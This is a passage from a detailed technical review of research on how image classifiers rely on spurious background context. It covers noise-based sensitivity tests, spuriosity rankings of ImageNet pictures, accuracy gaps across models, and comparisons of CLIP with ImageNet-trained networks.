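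The RIVAL10 study also found that transformers and adversarially trained ResNets were less sensitive to the object. Its outlines cover whole objects, so gaps in the automatic masks can't explain the agreement between the two studies. But it had to retrain part of each network for its ten classes, and because it also used noise, its results make it just as hard to tell reliance on context from tolerance of noise.

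Training may matter more than the type of network. The gap disappeared among networks that learned their features without labels, where transformers averaged 0.33 and ResNets 0.31. Singla and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from data augmentation, which alters training pictures by cropping, mixing or recoloring them. Many transformers need heavy augmentation, which can damage the object in a picture and may lead the network to rely more on the object's surroundings. The researchers stress that this is a conjecture and would take detailed experiments to test.

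The paper's own results are weak evidence that augmentation affects RCS. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch, without augmentation, had an RCS of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the ready-made ResNet-50. This difference between two networks of the same design is almost as large as the difference between the average convolutional network and the average transformer. Augmentation isn't the only possible reason, since the network trained from scratch had also never seen the test pictures.

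More recently, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared three versions of the same transformer, each trained with a different method, without adding noise. A transformer can process a picture with some patches missing, so they removed one of the picture's 196 patches at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the average effect of patches outside the box around the object by the average effect of those inside.

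On pictures that all three networks classified correctly, this ratio was 0.54 for ordinary training with labels, 0.33 for DINO, which learns from unlabeled pictures, and 0.61 for MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures. The training method therefore makes a difference, but learning without labels doesn't by itself reduce reliance on context. Kang and colleagues included no convolutional networks, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim about transformers. Removing a single patch is also a weak test of reliance on a cue that covers many patches, since a lake with one square missing still looks like a lake.

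### Objections to noise tests

Wang and colleagues, a group that includes both Singla and Feizi, later gave up noise as their main measure. They raised three objections in their paper, first posted in December 2022:

- The noisy pictures are unnatural. A classifier's reaction to them may not resemble its reaction to a real photograph of an otter on land.
- The results depend on the strength and total amount of noise, and more than Wang and colleagues consider acceptable.
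- Networks differ in how well they tolerate noise. Some, particularly newer transformers, even train with noise as a form of augmentation, so equal drops in accuracy need not mean equal reliance.

They raise these objections to the 2021 test, but the revised test also uses unnatural pictures and a single noise level. RCS was meant to address the third problem, but the results for transformers show that it does so only partly.

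The first objection also weakens Singla and colleagues' basic argument for the test, which is that noise in a region the model doesn't use should have no effect, so any loss of accuracy shows that the model uses the region. Noise adds something to the picture as well as obscuring what was there, so a network that ignored a plain blue sky might still react to a sky full of speckles.

One way to check the noise test is to compare it with a different method on the same pictures. Kang and colleagues did this for 4,375 pictures from 20 classes of the first dataset. For each picture, they checked whether noise outside the core mask lowered the network's confidence more than noise inside it, and whether removing patches gave the same result. The two methods agreed on 59.5 to 79.5 percent of the pictures, depending on the network and on how they summarized the effects of the patches. This isn't much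 agreement, although Kang and colleagues consider it broadly consistent. If each method flagged one picture in five at random, they would agree 68 percent of the time. Kang and colleagues note that the coarse masks and artifacts of the noise could explain the disagreement, but weaknesses in their own method could too.

Wang and colleagues also altered the marked regions by turning them gray to remove color, blurring them to remove fine detail, or cutting them into squares and rotating each square to break up shapes. For spurious features, they left out any part of the region that overlapped the core mask. They then measured the change in accuracy for all 5,000 class-feature pairs in a ResNet-50 and a small transformer.

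The changes in the two networks had a correlation of 0.72 across the pairs, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the networks rely on features in the same way. The correlation suggests that the same cues tend to matter to both networks, but it can't show that they matter equally, because a network that always lost half as much as another would still correlate with it perfectly. For instance, rotating the squares often hurt the ResNet but hardly affected the transformer.

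These alterations can also show which information in a region a network uses. For one picture of a bookcase, rotating square patches of the books changed the prediction to "tobacco shop", so the network apparently relied on the books' shapes. For a picture of a desktop computer, blurring the keyboard and desk improved the prediction, so those details had been misleading.

### Training with noise outside the object

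The masks can also serve to train a network. Singla and colleagues proposed *Core Risk Minimization*, or CoRM, which changes the goal of training. The network should still predict the right class when there is noise everywhere outside the core mask *c*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{L}_\theta\big(x + \sigma\, z \odot (1-c),\, y\big)\right]$$

If an image has no core mask, the method treats the whole image as core and trains on it without adding noise.

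In practice, they add one random sample of noise per picture. Networks tended to adapt too closely to the noise and did worse on clean pictures, so the researchers left some randomly chosen batches clean. They also added a penalty on the *gradient*, which measures how strongly the loss would react to a small change in each pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sal}} = \left\|(1-c) \odot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)\right\|^2$$

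Keeping this small outside the core mask makes the network less sensitive to the context. The researchers trained ResNet-50s with and without each method and averaged the results over four runs.

| Training | No noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.37% | 52.02% | 12.12% | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core mask | 73.74% | 59.23% | 11.49% | 0.692 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% | 54.37% | 12.37% | 0.633 |
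| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% | 8.97% | 0.759 |

With both methods, core accuracy rose by almost 12 points, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the network was trained with the kind of noise used in the test. But a network that had only become used to noise should also have improved when the noise was on the object, and spurious accuracy fell instead, although the fall is small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment doesn't include a network trained with noise over the whole picture, which would have separated the effect of getting used to noise from that of relying less on spurious features. It also doesn't test whether the trained network does better on natural pictures with unusual context.

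Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, treat random noise as a simple baseline and explain why it can fail. Suppose that *D* irrelevant inputs each reveal the label perfectly, while the one relevant input is a little unreliable, with variance 1/*K*. If a linear model trains with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant inputs, it gives the relevant input a weight of

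$$\frac{K}{K+D}$$

With *K* = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but only about 0.01 for a thousand. The model can cancel most of the noise by averaging the irrelevant inputs, as a classifier might do with the pixels of a pond.

Their alternative is to search for the change to the irrelevant region that most harms the model's predictions and train against it, as adversarial training does for whole pictures. They tested this on about 600 pictures from six classes of the first Salient ImageNet. Standard training gave an RCS of 0.479 and an accuracy of 96.4 percent. Training against the worst changes, combined with a gradient penalty, raised RCS to 0.650 and lowered accuracy to 94.6 percent. They report no result for random noise on these pictures, but the worst-case method did clearly better than random noise on their three other datasets. One of these is a skin cancer task where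 half of the harmless images contain a colored patch. There, training with random noise did no better than standard training on the group of pictures with the lowest accuracy.

*AttributionScanner* (2024), a visual tool for finding groups of images on which a model may be unreliable, also uses CoRM and the four measures in the table above. It gets its training signal from users, who mark groups of images as spurious, and it can automatically extend their marks to other groups.

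## Ranking images by how much spurious context they contain

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues replaced the noise test with a measure that leaves the pictures unaltered. They sort ImageNet's existing photographs from most to least spurious context. If 5 percent of 1,300 otter pictures show the animal on land, an auditor has 65 real photographs of the situation to test. It is difficult to find them without paying someone to look at all 1,300.

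Earlier in 2022, some of the same researchers, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, had ranked the training images of the 15 Hard ImageNet classes by the activations of the classes' spurious features. This gave them the images with strong and weak spurious context that they needed to refit a network's last layer.

### The spuriosity score

Once workers have labeled a feature as spurious for a class, its activation can serve as a rough measure of how much of the cue a picture contains. For an image *x* of class *c*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues define *spuriosity* as

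$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j \in S_c} \frac{\phi(x)_j - \mu_{cj}}{\sigma_{cj}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $\phi(x)_j$ is the activation of feature *j*, and $\mu_{cj}$ and $\sigma_{cj}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the images of the class. Each term is the number of standard deviations the image's activation is above or below the class mean, and the score is the average of the terms.

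Suppose a hypothetical class has two spurious features. Feature A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and feature B has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Picture | Activation of A | Activation of B | Terms | Spuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 and 2.0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a feature with large activations from dominating the score.

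The score compares a picture only with others of its class, so a low value doesn't mean the cue is absent. Even the lowest-ranked pictures of a space bar will probably show other keys. The order at the bottom can also be close to arbitrary, because activations in this layer of a ResNet can't be negative. No picture in the example can therefore score below −2, and if many pictures lack both cues, they all score near that value.

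### Classes that have no ranking

The formula averages over a class's spurious features, so it is undefined for classes that have none. Workers found no spurious features for 643 of the 1,000 classes, which leaves about 457,000 training images in 357 classes to rank.

Context can matter for a class even when its images have no ranking. For example, the Maryland audit missed the bird feeders in hummingbird pictures and the eucalyptus in koala pictures, so nobody can use its labels to find pictures of hummingbirds away from a feeder.

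Most of the ranked classes have few spurious features. The 15 Hard ImageNet classes account for 75 of the 630, which leaves 555 for the other 342 classes. At least 129 of those classes must therefore have exactly one, so their images are ranked by a single unit's activations.

### Otters on land and lighters without a flame

The highest-ranked otter images show the animals in water, and the lowest-ranked show them on land. The highest-ranked lighter images show a flame burning in the dark, and the lowest-ranked show no flame.

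The low-ranked pictures are useful because they show correctly labeled otters without the usual water, and they need no editing. A classifier that recognizes otters by their fur and shape should do about as well on them as on the others, while one that depends on water should do worse. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pictures the *spurious gap*.

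They also describe images with low activations as natural counterfactuals, which overstates the comparison a little. A true counterfactual would be the same photograph with only the water removed. An otter on land may also be standing instead of floating, and farther from the camera. In photos of lighters, the flame and the dark background tend to disappear together, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show which of them mattered.

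Object size may also differ between the two ends of the ranking. A unit's activation is averaged over the whole picture, so a wide shot of a pond with a small otter will tend to score higher than a close-up of an otter in the same pond. Fatima and colleagues found that classifiers have more trouble with small objects. If high-ranked pictures show smaller animals, the size difference lowers accuracy at the high end and makes the network look less dependent on water than it is.

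### How well the ranking tracks the cue

The evidence for the ranking is strongest for the images at the top. In the heatmap study described earlier, workers judged that most spurious features mark the same thing across the 260 images that activate them most, or about a fifth of a class. They judged each feature separately, so the study doesn't directly test a ranking that combines several features. In classes with only one spurious feature, though, the combined ranking is the same as the ranking by that feature.

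The study didn't cover the other four fifths. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues rely mostly on visual inspection for the low-ranked images, and their examples look right. But a few pictures of otters on land aren't enough to show how many of the low-ranked images still contain water.

Repeating the heatmap study at the low end of the ranking wouldn't help much, because a heatmap marks some part of every picture, even those without water. It would be more useful to show people a random sample of otter pictures without heatmaps, ask whether they see water, and compare their answers with the scores. That would also test the middle of the ranking, where people's understanding of a unit is weakest, judging by what Zimmermann and colleagues found for units in other networks.

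Some errors in the ranking make the spurious gap smaller. For example, if the water unit responds to open water but not to muddy streams, some images of otters in streams will rank low, which makes the two ends of the ranking more alike.

A wrong label is worse, because it can make a classifier seem to rely on context when it doesn't. In the close vote on the Alpine ibex, two workers thought the feature was part of the animal. If they were right, the ibex is hard to see in the feature's low-activation pictures. Any classifier would then show a spurious gap, because it would do worse on those pictures even if it ignored mountains completely.

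### What a single score hides

Pictures 2 and 3 in the invented example both score 0, although picture 2 has an average amount of each cue and picture 3 has none of A and a lot of B. Someone who looks only at the score can't tell them apart. A classifier that depends on A and ignores B may misclassify picture 3 but classify picture 2 correctly.

The formula also gives every feature the same weight, whether or not the classifier under study uses it. If two of a class's three spurious features respond to water, water makes up two thirds of the score.

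Averaging has an advantage, however. An image that lacks one cue may contain another that helps the classifier just as much, but the lowest-ranked images tend to be low in all the labeled cues at once, which makes them a harder test. A large gap identifies a class with a problem but not the cue responsible, so an auditor has to go back to the separate features to find it.

### Birds and faces

The ImageNet labels can't be used for other datasets, which have different classes. Adversarially training a new network for each dataset would take a lot of computation. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the robust ImageNet network frozen and fitting only a new linear layer, as in the earlier Celeb-A example. A person can then inspect the most important features for each new class.

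They tried this on three datasets.

| Dataset | What the new layer predicts | Accuracy | Spurious context found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 77.6% | Backgrounds |
| Celeb-A | Hair color | 95.3% | Skin color |
| UTKFace | Gender | 86.5% | Suit and tie, the color pink, glasses (for UTKFace as a whole) |
| UTKFace | Race | 66.7% | |

Waterbirds is the closest of the three to a test with a known answer. Its images show cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and most water birds in the training set have a water background. The method correctly identified the backgrounds as spurious features.

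The accuracy on Waterbirds is unimpressive, though. Land birds make up about 78 percent of the standard test set, so if Moayeri, Wang and colleagues measured the 77.6 percent on that set, always answering "land bird" would do just as well. This doesn't undermine the finding about backgrounds, since a layer that relies on them will do badly when the birds are on the wrong ones. But the accuracy doesn't show that the frozen features are good at recognizing birds.

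Nobody planted the cues in the two face datasets, so the results there are closer to discoveries. They also raise the problem of the burning match again. Skin color is not part of a person's hair, but a classifier that uses one to guess the other has learned a relationship that also holds outside the dataset.

A frozen network limits what this kind of audit can find. Its units learned features that help distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, few of which involve faces. The lower accuracy for race suggests that the units miss some features a network trained on faces would use, possibly including other spurious cues. The audit's findings also apply only to the new linear layer, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same faces may rely on other features.

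### Later uses

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing What's Not There*, used the Hard ImageNet rankings to test multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The team is also from Maryland and includes two of the researchers who created the rankings. For each of the 15 classes, they took the 50 highest-ranked and the 50 lowest-ranked pictures and asked the model, in three wordings, whether it saw the object. The gap is the difference between the two groups in how often the model answered "yes".

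They also calculated how large a gap chance could produce. For each class, they shuffled the images 16 times and kept the largest gap, then repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. The table shows gaps in percentage points, averaged over the 15 classes.

| Model | Hard ImageNet ranking | Largest of 16 random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
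| GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 9.1 |

The ranking does better than chance for all four models, although its gap is only slightly larger than the largest gap from 16 random orders for three of them, and smaller for GPT-4o-mini. A single random order would give an average gap of zero, whereas the largest of 16 would be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero if random gaps follow a bell curve. For GPT-4o-mini, this implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for one class and 1.3 points for an average over 15 classes. The ranking's gap of 6.3 points is nearly five times the latter, and the other three models exceed chance by even more.

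The ranking based on the crowd's labels is therefore relevant to models built years later and trained very differently. However, the gaps between the two ends of the ranking don't show that context is the cause, because they would also appear if the object were hard to see in the low-ranked images.

Hosseini and colleagues also built their own rankings, partly because crowd workers had found no spurious cue for nearly two thirds of ImageNet classes. Their system, SpurLens, ranks images by one named cue at a time, such as "goalie stick" for hockey puck. An image's score is an object detector's confidence in detecting the cue, or zero if it detects nothing.

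On Hard ImageNet, the average gaps were 5.9 points for Qwen2-VL and between 12.6 and 15.0 for the other three models in the table. Some of the lead over the original ranking comes from trying up to 32 cues per class for each model and keeping the one with the largest gap. Still, ranking by single cues shows differences that an average would hide. For the class "space bar", the cue with the largest gap was a screen for GPT-4o-mini and a desk for Llama-3.2.

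A named cue is also easy to check. The researchers looked at pictures from both ends of each ranking and discarded cues that were missing at the top or present at the bottom. They discarded "liana", a kind of vine that GPT-4 had suggested for howler monkeys, because the detector matched the word to a woman's name and marked all the women in the dataset. Detectors also worked poorly on "sunlight" and "shade", so this approach favors cues that are distinct objects. The units of a network, however, can respond to a texture or a kind of light that has no obvious name.

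In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used the original ranking to test only the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images. For each class, they set aside the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked pictures and trained simple classifiers on the rest. These classifiers also recognized the high-ranked pictures more often, by an average of 8.2 points in one setup, so at least some of the reliance on context probably arises before the language model is involved. The gaps for each class correlated only weakly with those in the full model (0.25), which could easily be chance with 15 classes.

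Fatima and colleagues cite the rankings but sorted whole classes instead of single images, using how often a network still predicts the right class after the object is erased. They then pasted objects from classes at one end of this ranking, nearly all of them dog breeds, onto backgrounds from the other end, such as snorkel and volleyball scenes. All three networks they tested did far worse on these images than on ones with backgrounds from random classes. Part of that drop may be due to similarity between dog breeds, since a shrunken Maltese is easy to mistake for a Shih-Tzu on any background.

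## Accuracy gaps across models and classes

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues used their spuriosity rankings to compare how much 89 classifiers depend on context. They presented the final version of this work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

### The spurious gap

They tested the models on validation pictures, since ordinary ImageNet classifiers have already trained on the rest. Each class has 50 of these. For each of the 357 classes with a ranking, they took the ten pictures with the highest spuriosity, $H_c$, and the ten with the lowest, $L_c$. The *spurious gap* for class *c* is the difference in accuracy:

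$$g_c = \mathrm{acc}(H_c) - \mathrm{acc}(L_c)$$

If a model recognizes nine of the ten otter images with the most water and six of the ten with the least, its accuracy gap for otters is 30 percentage points. The model's overall gap is the average of the gaps for all 357 classes.

One extra mistake changes a class gap by 10 points, so the gap for one model on one class is imprecise. If a model is right 80 percent of the time at both ends, its class gaps still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. For the average gap over 357 classes, the standard deviation is about one point.

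All 89 models were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked pictures. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, though they may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of pictures, such as the animals' poses.

### Which classes have large gaps

Gaps varied 3.1 times as much across classes as across models, and different models tended to have large gaps for the same classes. The reported average correlation between two models' class gaps was 0.69, but this number is the correlation coefficient *r* in the main text and *r*² in an appendix. The agreement is substantial either way, since one model's class gaps account for 48 percent of the variation in another's if the number is *r*, and 69 percent if it is *r*² (which would make *r* 0.83).

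Moayeri, Wang and colleagues infer that training data shapes this bias more than architecture or training method does. Most of the 89 models learned from the same images, and transformers and ResNets mostly have trouble with the same classes. If architecture mattered most, those classes should differ.

A weakness of this inference is that the training data hardly varies in the comparison. If networks of many designs train on ImageNet and end up with similar class gaps, this shows that design has little effect on which classes have large gaps, but not that the data is responsible. Some objects may be harder to recognize without their usual surroundings, whatever a network has trained on.

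The models also share their test pictures. Suppose that within a class, the share of the 89 models that recognize a picture has a standard deviation of 30 points, because some pictures are easy for nearly every model and others hard. If someone then picked two groups of ten at random, the difference between their average accuracies would have a standard deviation of

$$30 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

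Adding more models wouldn't reduce this, because they would all be tested on the same 20 pictures. The 30 points are made up, but 13 points is not small next to average gaps of 10 to 30. So some of the variation across classes and some of the correlation between models probably come from which pictures happened to land at each end. Computing the same correlation for randomly chosen groups of ten pictures would show how much.

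A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If one network's gaps were a third of another's in every class, the two would correlate perfectly. The largest average gap of any model was about three times the smallest, so the choice of model still matters a good deal. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that networks trained on the same pictures tend to have their largest gaps in the same classes, though the size of those gaps varies greatly between networks.

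CLIP is the main exception to the shared training set. Its class gaps correlated least with those of the other models, as expected if the training data affects the gaps. But CLIP also differs in its training method and in how it picks a class, and any of these differences could explain the low correlation. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. A model that picks a class by its name could confuse them at both ends of the ranking, which would produce a gap near zero for reasons unrelated to context.

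### When only the training method changes

A better test keeps the data fixed and changes one thing about the training. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) did this with adversarial training, the method used to train the robust model in the Maryland audits, and found that it makes networks rely more on context.

A linear model shows why. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of one core and one spurious feature, each of which predicts the label equally well. An attacker who may change the features by a total Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ can move the score by at most

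$$\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{\theta_{\text{core}}^2+\theta_{\text{spur}}^2}$$

An attacker can shift the model's output by up to $\varepsilon$ when all the weight is on the core feature ($\theta_{\text{core}} = 1$), but by only about $0.71\,\varepsilon$ when the weight is split evenly, because the attacker has to spread the change over two features. Adversarial training therefore favors the split, even though the core feature is sufficient without an attacker.

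The result depends on how the attack is limited. If the attacker may instead change *every* feature by up to $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ limit), the score can move by $\varepsilon\,(|\theta_{\text{core}}|+|\theta_{\text{spur}}|)$. This equals $\varepsilon$ with or without the split, so the spurious feature offers no protection. In the fuller analysis, it helps again when its scale is larger than the core feature's, because a change of the same size then disturbs it less. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are completely separate, which they rarely are in a photograph.

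Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, in two sizes, each trained with either the Euclidean or the $\ell_\infty$ limit at five strengths. On Waterbirds, all ten networks with the Euclidean limit lost more accuracy than a standard network of the same size when the background didn't match the bird, as did six of the ten with the $\ell_\infty$ limit. On the edited pictures from *Noise or Signal*, a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced those from the object's own class, while one trained with the Euclidean limit at $\varepsilon = 5$ lost 18.9 percent.

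Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could explain part of such losses. To check, the researchers compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on two other test sets. ImageNet-C contains pictures that are blurred or otherwise corrupted throughout, but the objects remain in their usual surroundings. The robust networks lost about as much accuracy on it as their lower ImageNet accuracy would suggest. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, which contains household objects that workers photographed in their homes, in unusual places and from unusual angles. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so it doesn't test context alone, but the pattern agrees with the other results.

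Changing the training method can nearly double a network's dependence on backgrounds, even when the data stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that data matters more than method.

### Can one robust model choose the features for all the others?

All the spurious features in the Maryland audits come from one network, trained with the Euclidean limit. They may be peculiar to that network and of little relevance to others.

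The 89 models are good evidence against the objection that the features matter only to the robust model. If that were true, the other networks should do about equally well at both ends of the rankings, but every one of them did worse at the low end. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues also cite the correlation between the networks' class gaps. This is weaker evidence, because the correlation comes partly from testing the networks on the same images, but it suggests that the features matter to different networks in roughly the same classes.

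None of this addresses the cues that the robust model missed. If a network relies on a cue that none of the labeled features responds to, images with and without that cue can appear anywhere in the ranking, so the spurious gap won't reflect it. This is most likely for a network trained on different images, which makes CLIP the most useful case.

### Three conflicting results for CLIP

In their introduction, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues call CLIP the most biased of the models, but in their results it has the highest *effective robustness*. In the earlier noise test by Singla and colleagues, two CLIP transformers had the lowest Relative Core Sensitivity, which suggested that they rely heavily on context.

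Effective robustness comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Models that are more accurate on ordinary test pictures also tend to be more accurate on unusual ones, so a high score on unusual pictures may only mean that a model is good in general. Effective robustness is the part of the score that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many baseline models:

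$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here *x* is a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and expit is the inverse of the logit. The formula uses the logit because the two accuracies are almost linearly related on that scale. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the unusual pictures minus $\beta(x)$.

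In a spuriosity ranking, the low-ranked pictures are the unusual ones. The invented example below uses accuracy on high-ranked pictures to make the prediction, with *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.21.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on high-ranked pictures | 95% | 75% |
| Predicted accuracy on low-ranked pictures | 85% | 47% |
| Actual accuracy on low-ranked pictures | 85% | 55% |
| Spurious gap | 10 points | 20 points |
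| Effective robustness | 0 points | +8 points |

Network B has twice the gap of network A, but a typical network with 75 percent accuracy on the high-ranked pictures would have a gap of 28 points. Network B is therefore more biased than network A when measured by the plain gap, but more robust when each gap is compared with what is typical at that network's accuracy. The same could well be true of CLIP, since it is less accurate on ImageNet classes than most networks trained on them. If "most biased" refers to the plain gap, both statements can be true.

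The accuracy gap shows how much worse CLIP will do on an otter out of water. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out whether something about CLIP's training makes it depend less on context.

The noise result deserves the least weight of the three, because low-ranked photographs are closer to practical concerns than noisy ones are, and because a network can get a low score just by being robust to noise on the object. The score also depends on the type of network, averaging 0.25 for CLIP's ResNets and 0.13 for its transformers. Each is below the average for its type of network, so architecture doesn't fully explain CLIP's low scores.

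### Tests that favor one kind of training data

Effective robustness also has a weakness when the models were trained on different data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. The unusual pictures came from ImageNet-V2, a later test set for the ImageNet classes. The YFCC models looked more robust when the researchers predicted accuracy on these pictures from accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when they predicted it from accuracy on YFCC pictures.

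The reason is simple. A model does relatively badly on a reference set that doesn't match its training data, so the formula predicts a low score on the unusual pictures, and the model easily beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues therefore predict from both reference sets at once:

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

This change removed most of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models. The study didn't test spuriosity rankings, but the same problem applies to them because the ranked images all come from ImageNet. CLIP's high effective robustness may therefore partly reflect a reference set that doesn't suit it.

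The cues also come from a network trained on ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the spuriosity rankings, used a CLIP model to choose the cues instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they looked for two backgrounds on which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes and about 13,000 photographs.

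For some classes, that CLIP model's accuracy varied widely with the background. It recognized 87.8 percent of vultures against the sky but 41.8 percent of those in trees, and 93.6 percent of black swans on water but 68.9 percent of those on earth. The Maryland workers had labeled a water feature spurious for black swan, so at least one of the cues they identified also seems to matter to CLIP, even in photographs from a different source.

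The table compares other CLIP models with two networks trained on ImageNet labels.

| Network | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (much larger) | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
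| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

The second and fourth rows make the best comparison because the networks have the same architecture and the same accuracy on easy backgrounds. On hard backgrounds, the network trained on ImageNet was 4.4 points more accurate. This reverses the result from the spuriosity rankings, where CLIP did better than expected from its accuracy.

Both results are limited because each test is likely to be hardest for models that resemble the one used to build it. Wang, Lin and colleagues kept the backgrounds that a CLIP model had trouble with, and the Maryland audit used labeled features from an ImageNet model. CLIP therefore seems to rely on partly different cues from ImageNet models, rather than being more or less dependent on context in general. A test built from one model's cues can understate how much another model relies on context.

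CounterAnimal also gives mixed evidence on whether data or architecture affects the accuracy drop more. Filtered data reduced the drop from 20.0 to 14.4 points with the same architecture, and a much larger network reduced it to 10.6 with the same data. Among networks trained on ImageNet, drops ranged from about 8 points for the best to 20 for AlexNet, a much older design. Adding data without better filtering had little effect. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pictures, reduced the drop for ViT-B/16 only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

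Wang, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each kind of object usually had a background of a particular color. Training it to match pictures with captions made it no more robust to a change of background color than training it on labels, so in that experiment the association in the data mattered more than the training method.

### When context lowers accuracy

In 15.7 percent of the ranked classes, or about 56, the gap is negative, meaning models did better on pictures with weak spurious cues. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, since each class has so few pictures, but the largest are not. For car wheel, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the pictures where the car's body is prominent.

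Moayeri, Wang and colleagues explain this as a collision between classes. The car's body is spurious for car wheel but core for classes such as sports car, and a unit that responds to the body adds to both scores. Suppose the unit's weight is 0.3 for car wheel and 0.9 for sports car. Raising its activation by 1 raises the car wheel score by 0.3 and the sports car score by 0.9, so car wheel loses 0.6 relative to sports car. The feature can therefore rank among the five most important for car wheel and still push the prediction away from it, because feature importance doesn't account for the scores of other classes.

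Of the features that workers labeled spurious for some class, 63.8 percent are core for another. Most of these overlaps don't produce a negative gap, presumably because the other class is easy to rule out. For example, the mountain feature is spurious for ibex and core for volcano, but an ibex on a mountain doesn't look much like a volcano.

A network that ignored the car's body would do about equally well on both groups of wheels, so a negative gap doesn't mean that a network ignores context. Positive and negative gaps cancel in a model's average, so the average can be small even when individual gaps are large.

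### Pictures with more than one right answer

Many of these errors arise largely because ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even when more than one would fit. When a photograph of a whole sports car is labeled "car wheel", the test counts a prediction of "sports car" as wrong, although that label fits just as well.

In the five classes with the worst negative gaps, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found that 80 percent of the high-ranked pictures contained several objects, compared with 8 percent of the low-ranked ones. The ImageNet organizers would have missed this when they checked their labels, because they checked whether the labeled object was in the picture, and in these pictures it usually is.

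A strongly negative gap is therefore a useful sign of labeling problems. Someone cleaning up the dataset could start with the high-ranked pictures of such classes instead of checking all 1,000 classes. However, these classes also distort measurements of reliance on context, because they lower a model's average gap more because of how ImageNet assigns labels than because of how the model recognizes wheels.

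### Retuning the last layer

The rankings can also be used to choose training pictures for reducing a network's reliance on context. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues retuned only the last layer on 100 low-ranked training pictures per class. When few of the otter pictures show water, a large weight from the water unit to "otter" no longer helps lower the training loss, but large weights from units for fur and whiskers still do.

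This retuning reduced the spurious gaps by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retuning on random pictures or on pictures that the network had misclassified did worse. The random pictures are an important control because they show that extra training of the last layer isn't enough by itself. Misclassified pictures are a natural choice when there are no spuriosity labels, since they should include many objects in unusual surroundings. But they also include pictures that are blurry or have several objects, and a network may learn little about context from those.

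The result is much better than the one for Hard ImageNet, where refitting the last layer had little effect. Half of the pictures in that experiment had the strongest context, so the old associations remained useful. Its 15 classes are also unusually difficult, and the researchers measured success differently, by covering the object.

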